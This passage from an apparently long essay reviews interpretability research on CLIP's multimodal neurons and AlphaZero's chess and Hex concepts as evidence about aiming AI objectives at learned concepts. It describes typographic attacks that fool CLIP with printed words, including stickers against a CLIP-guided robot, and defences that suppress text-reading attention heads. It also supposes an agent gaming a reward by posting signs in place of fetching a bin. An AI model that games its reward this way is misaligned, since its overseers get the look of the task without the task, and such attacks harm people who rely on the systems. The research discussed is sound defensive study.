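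Goh and colleagues called such units *multimodal neurons*. They are in CLIP's image encoder, so they respond only to images, and "text" here means writing in a picture. Other units in the same layer respond to emotions, religions, brands, holidays and art styles. The unit for yellow responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues judged about three quarters of a sample of 50 units from this layer to be interpretable.

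Multimodal neurons do resemble human concepts, but loosely. Unit 244 responds to actual spiders as well as to Spider-Man, though even a child can tell them apart. Goh and colleagues warned that the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use for the biological version, might encourage people to overinterpret the artificial ones. They thought of a multimodal neuron as something like a topic, which includes whatever tends to come up in the same context. They also noted that CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it recognises and represents them with combinations of units.

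### One politician, and a map of the world

The images that activate a unit most can be misleading about what it does at ordinary activation levels. Goh and colleagues therefore collected about 650 images that activated one unit to different degrees and sorted them by hand without knowing their activations. Of the images with an activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% related to Donald Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Its activation was negative for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Only four images in the sample suggested these negative responses, so the researchers checked them by searching the web for "black rights" and "gay rights". The top ten images for each search produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero.

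The 90% figure means that when the unit is very active, the picture is almost certainly related to Trump, which includes caricatures, effigies and campaign hats as well as Trump himself. It does not measure how many pictures of Trump leave the unit less active, a limit of the method that Goh and colleagues pointed out. They described the unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. An optimiser that increases the unit's activity might therefore end up at the person if it stays within the kind of pictures the researchers tested, which all came from the internet. As with the tree units, it need not stay within those.

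Region units respond to place names, architecture, wildlife, clothing and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group, and many of them respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of the layer's units are regional. They sorted more than 400 images for a unit that responds to East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. At medium levels, which are far more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A designer who used this unit as a pointer would therefore get something like "East African nations" with a high cut-off and something closer to "black people" with a lower one.

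Surprisingly, the unit for the United States usually doesn't respond to the names of American cities, while more specific units, such as one for the West Coast, do. An objective that referred only to the United States unit might therefore leave out Los Angeles, although the unit's label doesn't indicate this.

The region neurons also provide some evidence about whether different models converge on the same units. Every CLIP model the researchers examined had a unit for Australia, but only some had one for the United Kingdom. In the others, a unit for Europe seemed to cover the country. The models may well have represented much the same facts, but they divided them between units differently, so a designer could not count on finding a particular unit in another model.

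### Jealousy as success plus grumpiness

Emotions are closer to human values than countries are, and CLIP devotes dozens of units to them. The unit for happiness responds to smiles and to words like "joy". There are many more words for emotions than there are such units, so Goh and colleagues looked at how the units combine. If one ignores where things are in the picture, the score between a picture and a text is approximately

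$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image units, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the text, and $W$ is a fixed table of weights. With a fixed text such as "I am feeling jealous", $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight for each image unit, and the largest weights identify the units that count as evidence for jealousy. The researchers then searched for small sets of units that distinguish one emotion from the others, and removed by hand those that respond to pairs of letters.

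This method represents jealousy as success plus grumpiness, boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise as celebration plus shock. To test causation, the researchers had CLIP process a blank image while they raised the activation of the top unit for each combination they presented. The score for the emotion word went up. Compressing all the emotion words to two factors roughly recovered two scales that psychologists use for moods: how pleasant a mood is and how aroused the person is.

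If a network represents human values at all, it probably does so in a similar way, as a weighted combination of units rather than a single dedicated unit. But some of the units in these combinations are troubling. The combination for "confident" includes a unit for overweight people, "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols, "pressured" includes one for Asian culture, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. These units may help CLIP match images to captions, but they aren't part of what the words mean. Goh and colleagues also stressed that the emotion units respond to cues and don't necessarily reflect how anyone in the picture feels.

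The units are still informative enough that Goh and colleagues could build a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using an average of only three CLIP units per class. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 56.4% of the photographs. This is poor by modern standards, but five random guesses would include the correct class only 0.5% of the time. One unit helped identify many kinds of bird, another many stringed instruments, and a third a less conventional group of classes related to water.

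CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's classes, so Goh and colleagues suggested that such a hierarchy may be a universal feature of learning systems. The similarity is less surprising, though, because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, and CLIP learned from English captions.

### The word "trash"

The second of the five steps is matching the boundaries of a human concept, and CLIP's ability to read suggested an unusually direct way to test this. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was using text to classify images and proposed attacking it with writing. The researchers first mislabelled household objects by hand and found that this often changed the classification. To measure how often these *typographic attacks* succeed, they then printed a word at the same eight places on photographs from ImageNet. The classifier, a probe trained on CLIP's activations,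 correctly identified 74.2% of the unaltered photographs. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the probe's first choice became the target class, and excluded photographs it had already assigned to that class.

| Printed text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
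| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found some of these words by examining what the units respond to. The unit for waste containers also responds to the words "trash" and "garbage", and the one for piggy banks responds to "cheap" and the dollar sign. Anyone who learns what a unit responds to therefore also learns how to fool it. This attack can be done by writing a word with a marker pen, while the attack on the ski resort picture required a computer search for an invisible change to the image.

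Goh and colleagues compared the failure to the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word's ink more slowly and less accurately when the word spells a different colour. CLIP, which cannot slow down, got a very high proportion of such images wrong.

The learned concept differs from the human one because it doesn't fully separate a thing from its name. A person can read the word "pizza" written across a dog and still know it is a dog. CLIP was trained only to match images with captions, and a written word is strong evidence about the caption. If a photograph has "pizza" written on it eight times, its caption may well mention pizza. The unit may therefore suit the training task well, and part of the mistake is labeling it "pizza" when a better label would be "pictures that people would describe with the word pizza".

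The same gap separates what people value from what they say about values. This is a practical problem for value pointing because text is easy to produce. An agent rewarded for the activity of a waste-container unit could fill the room with written signs instead of fetching a bin.

The weakness persisted in later models. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), typographic attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average in a benchmark called SCAM. The paper also uses printed stickers to attack a household robot that relies on CLIP to identify objects. The robot is a small but literal case of pointing, because its instructions refer to an object through a concept that a network has learned. Whoever controls the stickers can change which object the instructions pick out.

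### Separating reading from seeing

CLIP might have no distinction between a word and the thing it names, or it might represent both and then mix them up. Recent research supports the second possibility, which would be much better for a designer.

Early defences treated the network mostly as a black box. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists several, such as further training on simulated attacks and placing a learned token before each class name. Later researchers looked inside the network, mostly in versions of CLIP that divide the picture into patches and use *attention heads*, components that each collect information from some of the patches and pass it on to a summary of the whole picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports a causal intervention on a small set of these heads. Moving their attention away from the patches made typographic attacks less effective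 and moving it towards the patches made them more effective, so these heads carry the written word into the summary.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without any labelled examples. They split each head's output into many sparse features and collected the pictures that activate each one. For a feature $c$ with $N$ such pictures, they computed the average similarity between pairs:

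$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(I_i),\mathrm{CLIP}(I_j)\big)$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures resemble one another. A feature for similar-looking words such as "Tamron" and "Tabor" scores low because its pictures share nothing else. For a second measure, the researchers added text to unlabelled pictures to estimate how much the patches with text contribute to a feature. Liu and colleagues picked out the heads with the most extreme scores and turned those heads' attention away from the patches. Across five versions of CLIP and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%.

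The network therefore still held the information that the cat was a cat, and researchers could recover it by suppressing a few components. This is probably the most encouraging CLIP result for value pointing, since it suggests that designers can sometimes repair a badly bounded concept without retraining the network. But these researchers knew which confusion to look for. Radford had identified it five years earlier, anybody can see it in a picture, and thousands of test cases are easy to generate. If a network confused people's welfare with their expressions of approval, designers would first have to notice the confusion, and they might not have a clean set of examples in which the two differ.

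Bu and Gandelsman studied the same type of layer as Goh and colleagues, in a larger CLIP model, and found that a single unit can carry several related signals. They split each unit's contribution to the final image representation by the attention head it passes through. Each pairing of a unit with a head acts along a single direction. When they replaced every pair's contribution with its single best direction, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. When they did the same for whole units, it fell to 66.9%, and even four directions per unit gave only 70.0%. For example, one unit responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with a particular head responds most to butterflies on clothing. A designer who aimed an AI's objective at that unit would therefore be aiming at all of its signals. Bu and Gandelsman add that even the pairs respond to unrelated things.

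*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports sparse autoencoder features for smiles, groups of three, Ireland and Germany, which resemble the emotion, counting and region units reported in 2021. So the 2021 families probably weren't just a product of inspecting units one at a time.

### Prejudice in the captions

One unit that Goh and colleagues found responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether this was more than a quirk of one unit, they showed CLIP pictures of words and subtracted the average activation over 10,000 English words, to remove what all pictures of text have in common. The word closest to "terrorist", apart from words that contain "terror", was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. An immigration unit responds to Latin America on a map.

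These associations come from the data. The model's regional units were also unevenly distributed. Only about 4% were for Africa, which has about 15% of the world's population. Goh and colleagues also found that the combination of units for Russia responded strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon that some American white nationalists had adopted. They suspected that few Russians would see it as a symbol of their country, and that CLIP had learned an American view of Russia.

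This is a problem for value pointing because the usual checks would not catch it. A unit that links Islam with terrorism can be stable, easy to interpret and useful for matching captions. Other networks may even converge on it if they learn from the same websites, so convergence does not show that a concept is fair or accurate. If a machine's objective were to reduce "danger" and were attached to a concept like this, the machine might treat a mosque as part of that danger.

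A network can represent a prejudice without acting on it, just as a person can understand a stereotype without believing it. Goh and colleagues noted that explicit representations could sometimes help. CLIP has a unit for hate speech and sexual content, which might help it match a hateful image with a caption that argues against it. However, aiming an AI's objective at a concept makes it harder to separate representing a prejudice from acting on it, because everything the concept contains becomes part of the goal.

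### CLIP as evidence for natural abstractions

Alignment writers took up the result quickly. In December 2021, Callum McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* reviewed the evidence for and against the hypothesis. He found that the Spider-Man neuron groups things as people do and compared it to the Halle Berry neuron. He thought CLIP supported "at least a weak form" of the hypothesis, because a network's highest layers can form abstractions that closely track human ones. When a commenter asked for positive reasons to believe the hypothesis, McDougall mentioned CLIP again, along with the language model GPT-3.

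That conclusion is fair, but it covers only part of the hypothesis. CLIP is evidence of human-compatibility but only weak evidence of convergence, because the models Goh and colleagues compared were closely related. McDougall's passage on CLIP also omits typographic attacks, which are described in the same article as the Spider-Man unit and bear directly on how closely the abstractions match human ones.

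McDougall discussed other evidence that networks and people draw boundaries differently. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Such a classifier would probably label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. McDougall replied that these networks learn from still pictures, whereas humans evolved seeing things move and had to react to a leaping tiger before they could study its fur. He predicted that models trained on video would pay more attention to shape. John Wentworth added in a comment that architecture also plays a part, because convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture and so favour repeating patterns.

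This explanation is reasonable, and the prediction about video makes it testable. But if a network needs roughly human senses and a suitable architecture to learn the concept of shape, then a "wide variety" of learners will not learn it. McDougall accepted something close to this, and thought that how much an AI's concepts converge on human ones probably depends heavily on how well its data and knowledge match ours.

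Adversarial examples raise a harder problem. McDougall discussed a paper called *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which separates useful features from robustly useful ones. Suppose there are two classes, with $y = +1$ for one and $y = -1$ for the other, and let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature for picture $x$. The feature is useful if it goes with the right class on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change $\delta$:

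$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

The researchers trained a network on pictures they had processed so that only the non-robust features were useful. People generally can't recognize anything in these features, yet the network did well on ordinary test pictures. The processed pictures also worked as training data for networks with other architectures.

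McDougall didn't think this significantly challenged the hypothesis. He pictured the two classes as clouds of points with a boundary between them. A boundary can separate the clouds correctly and still run so close to their centres that a tiny step crosses it. Training on adversarial examples turns the boundary to a more natural angle, so he attributed the problem to the data. But he agreed with the paper that robust and interpretable models will require building human assumptions into training, and that more data of the same kind would not be enough.

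His reply seems too generous to the hypothesis. The experiment found useful patterns that different networks share and people cannot see, which is convergence without human-compatibility, as with the high-low frequency detectors. If designers have to add the human assumptions themselves, then those assumptions, rather than the natural structure of the world, put the boundary in the right place.

### Olah's curve

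McDougall's explanations for these failures all used Chris Olah's idea of a "valley of confused abstractions". The phrase comes from a curve, described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), that plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. (evhub is the forum name of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who also supervised McDougall's review.) Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp, and beyond human performance the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

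On this view, texture bias and adversarial examples are flaws of weaker models that will disappear as models improve. McDougall thought any hump in the curve near human level would suggest some truth in the hypothesis. A curve that never fell again would suggest a very strong form of it, which he thought unlikely. A decline after the hump would matter for the third step, the formation of the concept in stronger systems, because designers could find human concepts in systems of roughly human ability but might lose them in the more powerful systems they most want to aim. Hubinger thought overseers with AI assistance might still be able to understand the alien concepts.

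There was little evidence for the curve. Hubinger's main example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than its weaker predecessor AlexNet. Daniel Filan, reviewing the article a year later, objected that one can't reason about a network's apparent concepts with much confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that a system can use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its parts. Neuroscientists have this problem with human brains, even though humans understand human concepts.

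Olah later played down the curve. In a discussion titled *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he said he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, based on unsystematic observations of a handful of image models. A network with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and larger image models are somewhat easier again. He offered several other explanations for this pattern, for instance that weaker models may memorise more of their training data or squeeze more features into the same units. The pattern may also be specific to vision. The researcher Neel Nanda had found that tiny language models are easier to interpret than large ones, and he thought the curve looked different for language. One commenter pointed to later work which found that scale alone does not make vision models more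 interpretable.

CLIP only partly fits the rising part of the curve. It is more capable than InceptionV1 and, consistent with the curve, has more abstract units. But Goh and colleagues concentrated on a mid-sized model, partly because they struggled to produce clear visualisations for the largest ones and didn't know why. That difficulty may reflect a limitation of the visualisation method, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger models become easier to interpret.

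### Did the captions put the concepts there?

One objection is that CLIP learned human concepts because humans wrote its captions. Someone who captions a picture of Spider-Man has already chosen to mention him rather than the angle of the light, and CLIP is trained to match the picture to that caption.

Much of what Goh and colleagues found fits the objection. They collected CLIP's data in 2019 and thought that data from 2016 would probably have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton. CLIP can recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts, and the matching region units respond, but the researchers found no case of it understanding a word in a non-Latin script. Its training data had been filtered to English. They also examined an earlier version that learned to predict captions word by word instead of matching them to pictures, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that the contrastive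 method isn't responsible for the concepts, but the earlier version also learned from human captions.

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, come closer to removing the captions. They studied a system that joined two separately trained models, an image encoder trained without any text and GPT-J, a language model trained without any images. A single linear layer between them, trained on captioned pictures, let the system describe pictures without any change to the language model.

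The researchers looked for where images are translated into words. The linear layer's output matched meaningful words no better than random input did, so the translation had to happen inside the language model. There they found units that respond to particular things in an image and promote related words. One responds to horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". When the researchers switched off up to 6,400 of the units that contributed most to a caption's first noun, the probability of that noun fell by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect.

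A linear layer can stretch, rotate and mix its inputs, but it can't create complicated new categories. The image encoder must therefore have already organised pictures in a way fairly compatible with how GPT-J organises words, even though no caption had influenced it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that captions are the only source of the match. The tree units in image generators are further evidence, since those networks had no captions or labels for trees either.

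This does not amount to independent discovery of human concepts, though. The units are in the language model, which learned from human writing, and the linear layer was trained on captions. Even the pictures come from people, who photograph horses far more often than bare wall and usually center the horse. Schwettmann and colleagues also studied only one such system.

The objection matters most to designers who want assurance that any powerful system will form human concepts, whatever it learns from. CLIP gives them little. The objection may matter less to designers who can choose the training data, since they want human concepts anyway, but they have to accept what comes with those concepts, including stereotypes and the confusion between a thing and its name. A cleaner test of convergence would use a system that learned from no human data, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing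 against itself.

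## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The AI company DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it play against itself without showing it any human games. It became stronger than the best human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for the concepts that human players use. Earlier networks with recognisable concepts, including CLIP, had learned from human data and did not outperform people. If AlphaZero had the same concepts as people, it could not have learned them from human captions or labels. McGrath and colleagues (2022) published a shorter, revised version of the paper in the journal *PNAS*. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

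Chess also comes close to Wentworth's proposed test of convergence, which was to train a system in a small artificial world and look inside it for abstractions that researchers already know. However, the network receives a separate grid for each kind of piece, so it never has to learn that bishops and knights differ, whereas a vision network has to learn to find trees among pixels. AlphaZero can show that a system learns human strategic ideas without human examples, but only in a game whose objects and goal people had already defined.

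### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's network takes a position $z^0$ and produces two outputs:

$$\mathbf{p},\, v = f_\theta(z^0)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each next move, and $v$ is the expected result of the game, between −1 and 1. A separate search program explores continuations and uses the network to evaluate them, which produces somewhat better moves than the network alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favours and the final result of each game, with no reward for human-like play. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

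McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved copies of the network along the way, and studied those copies without the search. The main body of the network has 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations across the 64 squares.

### Turning king safety into a number

The researchers defined a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One of the simplest is the bishop pair:

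$$c(z^0)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written functions to score a position. These concepts include material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, mostly for specific patterns such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

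They then picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a database of human games, and calculated the value of every concept and all of AlphaZero's activations for each position. After removing duplicates, they trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept.

A probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If $z^l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, the probe's prediction is

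$$g(z^l)=\mathbf{w}^\top z^l+b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes this into a probability. Training the probe means choosing $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z^l_n)-c(z^0_n)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the average squared error over $N$ positions. The second penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. AlphaZero's network stays fixed throughout.

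For concepts with a range of values, the researchers reported $r^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts similarly, so 50% correct scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8. They trained a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and saved copy, so they could see when in training and where in the network a concept became readable.

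### What the bishop pair shows about controls

McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's raw input as well as on its layers, and a concept counts as something the network has computed only if later layers predict it better than the input does. Without this comparison, a probe that detected the bishop pair almost perfectly from layer 10 would not show what AlphaZero had learned. One of the grids in the input contains a 1 wherever the player to move has a bishop, so a probe could add up the grid's 64 numbers and check whether the total is 2. It would be wrong only in the rare games where a player promotes a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour of square.

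The researchers also ran the probes on a network with random weights. Each layer outputs more than twice as many numbers as the input contains, and that alone might make some concepts easier to read.

A probe with so many weights can also fit random labels. If you replaced the bishop-pair labels with 100,000 random numbers, an ordinary regression with 16,384 weights and no penalty would still "explain" about 16% of their variation on the positions it was fitted to. McGrath and colleagues tested for this by training probes to predict a random number for each position, and these probes scored zero everywhere on new positions.

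The penalty also affects what a good score means. A probe could predict the number of one player's pieces from any layer, including the input, at any stage of training, but it could predict the *difference* between the two players' pieces only after training. The difference is also a weighted sum of numbers in the input, but that sum involves many squares, and the penalty keeps a probe from using so many. The trained network must therefore hold the difference in a more compact form. Knowing this is more useful for value pointing than knowing that the information is somewhere in the layer, because designers need something small enough to attach an objective to.

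### Which concepts the network represented

Many of the probes worked well:

| Concept | How well a probe could predict it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps on |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | High accuracy |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | High accuracy, rising throughout the network |
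| Stockfish's overall score for threats | Relatively low, with a peak in early layers |
| Stockfish's material imbalance | Falls in later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low even at its best |

The total score is the most surprising of these, because it combines everything Stockfish's programmers thought relevant to who is winning. The checkmate result is also interesting, because to recognise that threat the network must represent what the opponent could do next, even though it has a search program to explore future moves.

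The poorly predicted concepts mostly involved pawns, and a few had scores near zero in every layer. McGrath and colleagues suspected that the penalty was partly to blame, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and so more squares to track. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. In their example, a network marks a vulnerable queen on whichever square it stands, but a sparse probe might learn only the squares where queens are most often vulnerable.

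For most concepts, accuracy rose steeply over the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell. The later layers might be used to choose a move, or to compute things that were not on the researchers' list. The team also split activations into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts, and most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. Human concepts therefore describe the first half of the network much better than the second half, which is closer to its choice of move.

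### Where the network and Stockfish disagreed

Even the best probes made mistakes, some of which followed a pattern. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. This pattern appeared in the first combination of concept and layer they looked at, so they had not searched through several to find it.

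This is because the two engines search differently. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange.

The learned concept of "who is winning" differed from the hand-written one but was arguably better in these positions, which matters for the second step, matching boundaries. Advocates of value pointing hope for this kind of result, since a formula tends to leave out whatever its author expected another part of the system to handle. The case also shows that a concept's boundaries can depend on the system around the network, so further training with a different search might move them.

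All of these tests used positions from human games, which AlphaZero had not trained on, so the probes' success isn't limited to the kind of position in its training data. But nobody in this study searched, as an optimiser would, for positions that produce a high king-safety reading while the king is in danger.

### The order in which concepts appeared

A probe shows that a concept is readable, not that it affects the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues approached this by predicting AlphaZero's own output $v$ from a list of human concepts:

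$$\hat{v}(z^0)=\tanh\big(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{c}(z^0)+b\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(z^0)$ lists the values of the concepts, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. A large weight means AlphaZero's evaluation rises and falls with that concept.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After AlphaZero had trained for 128,000 steps, the weight of each piece in this prediction was close to its value in chess books, which count a queen as nine pawns. AlphaZero had learned the approximate relative values of the pieces from wins and losses alone.

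They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material was among the first to matter. King safety, threats and mobility became important later, mainly from 32,000 steps on, about when probes began to detect many concepts in the network. The two versions of the paper differ on some details. In the 2021 version, the researchers wrote that AlphaZero began to use material at 16,000 steps and that *space*, another of Stockfish's scores, emerged late. In the *PNAS* version, which includes error bars from three training runs, both become statistically significant at 2,000 steps. Both versions show the same general sequence from material to subtler concepts.

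Kramnik reached similar conclusions by studying matches between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The copy from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, and he thought the main reason was a better grasp of material. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, he saw the biggest change in king safety. By 128,000 steps, the system was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

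By contrast, probes could detect material imbalance in early layers but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation. So the network can represent a human concept that has little direct bearing on its output, and a designer who found the concept with a probe would not know this without checking.

### Two runs, similar concepts, different openings

The third step in the argument is that other systems will form the concept too. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, started from different random weights, and found that concepts developed in very similar ways. Two runs are better evidence of convergence than one, but both used the same architecture, rules and training method.

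Training runs that learned similar concepts did not always favor the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave the first reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second nearly as much. The difference is harmless here, but if an objective refers to a shared concept and leaves several options roughly tied, different systems may settle on different ones.

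AlphaZero also took a different route from human players. It began with nearly equal probabilities for all 20 possible first moves and gradually came to favor fewer of them. In recorded human games, almost everyone before 1800 opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves caught on later. The entropy of AlphaZero's first-move preferences, a measure of their variety, fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86, while the entropy of human preferences rose from 0.33 to 1.87. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner. If the comparison is fair, it slightly strengthens the case for convergence, since AlphaZero and humans reached similar concepts by different routes.

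### What the researchers could not establish

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes show only correlation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something else that accompanies king safety in ordinary games, and new test positions would not reveal this if the two also occurred together there. There is no value of $r^2$ above which a concept is definitely present, and most reconstructions were incomplete. A low score may mean that the network lacks the concept, or only that it weighs the concept's components differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's function is not a definitive measure of what people mean by king safety, since grandmasters and other engines would assess it differently.

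A causal intervention would help, but the researchers explain that it is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. They could instead alter the activations directly, as Bau and colleagues did with tree units, and see what changes in later layers. This might show whether the network uses the concept, but it could also create a combination of activations that no real position produces, in which case the output might be meaningless.

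### Hex, and the difference between representing and using

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested concept use more directly in an AlphaZero agent trained on Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A basic pattern is the *bridge*, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

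For each of nine such concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and trained probes on the agent's activations. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which preserved the information but made the bridges meaningless in Hex. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on rearranged ones.

Researchers then built 100 boards per concept to test the agent's play. On most of them, the agent could win only by answering the opponent's moves as the concept required. By the end of training, it could win with every concept that helps a player connect pieces.

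The agent did worse with *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn not to waste moves on these cells. The fully trained agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and probes detected dead cells less well than other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero may gain nothing by avoiding a wasted move if it is going to win or lose anyway.

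This is a counterexample to a simple version of the convergence claim. Dead cells are precisely defined and useful to people, but a very strong player can largely do without them. Whether a system learns a concept depends partly on what its training rewards, so if some human values don't affect a system's training score, it may represent them as poorly as this agent represents dead cells.

The agent's play began to improve before the probes did, which suggests that the search found the winning moves first and the network learned to imitate them. For part of training, then, the system could act on a concept that its network barely represented, and a designer who inspected only the network would have found little to aim an objective at.

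Lovering and colleagues also found evidence that the network had learned the board's layout from play, without being told which cells were next to each other. They compared the first layer's weights for different cells and found that, by the 15th of 20 saved copies of the network, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board.

The researchers did not run a causal test. For example, they did not show that the agent mishandles a bridge on boards where its network fails to represent one. In all the positive tests, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that had learned only to block such chains might pass many of them without distinguishing one pattern from another.

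### The response from alignment writers

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, one reader called the 2021 chess paper a significant improvement in the interpretability of systems that learn by trial and error, and said it made them moderately more optimistic about interpretability in general. Another said that networks with human-like concepts would be good news for alignment. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connected the result to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero had learned fairly interpretable abstractions without human data.

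The researchers could look for king safety because Stockfish's programmers had already written a function for it. The first reader also worried that nobody has such functions for the fuzzier concepts that matter outside games. This makes using the method for value pointing nearly circular, because anyone who could write a function that scores situations for fairness would already have done much of the work of specifying values.

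People can get around part of the problem by labeling examples of fairness as they label photographs of trees, since a probe needs labels rather than a formula. But human labels are scarcer and less reliable than the scores a function can automatically give a hundred thousand chess positions. They are least reliable in unusual cases, where designers most need to know the concept's boundaries. The first step therefore mostly holds up despite the worry, but the second is much harder to check.

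### Concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack

A probe for human concepts can find only concepts that people have already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They first circulated the work as a preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023).

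To get a rough measure of the variety in AlphaZero's games, the researchers first ran 17,184 positions from those games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in each set of activations. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions had nearly equal counts, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people. The extra directions in layer 19 were therefore a reason to look further, though they may not all correspond to useful ideas.

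To find individual concepts without labels, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. Let $z^+_t$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z^-_t$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred sequence always scores at least as high:

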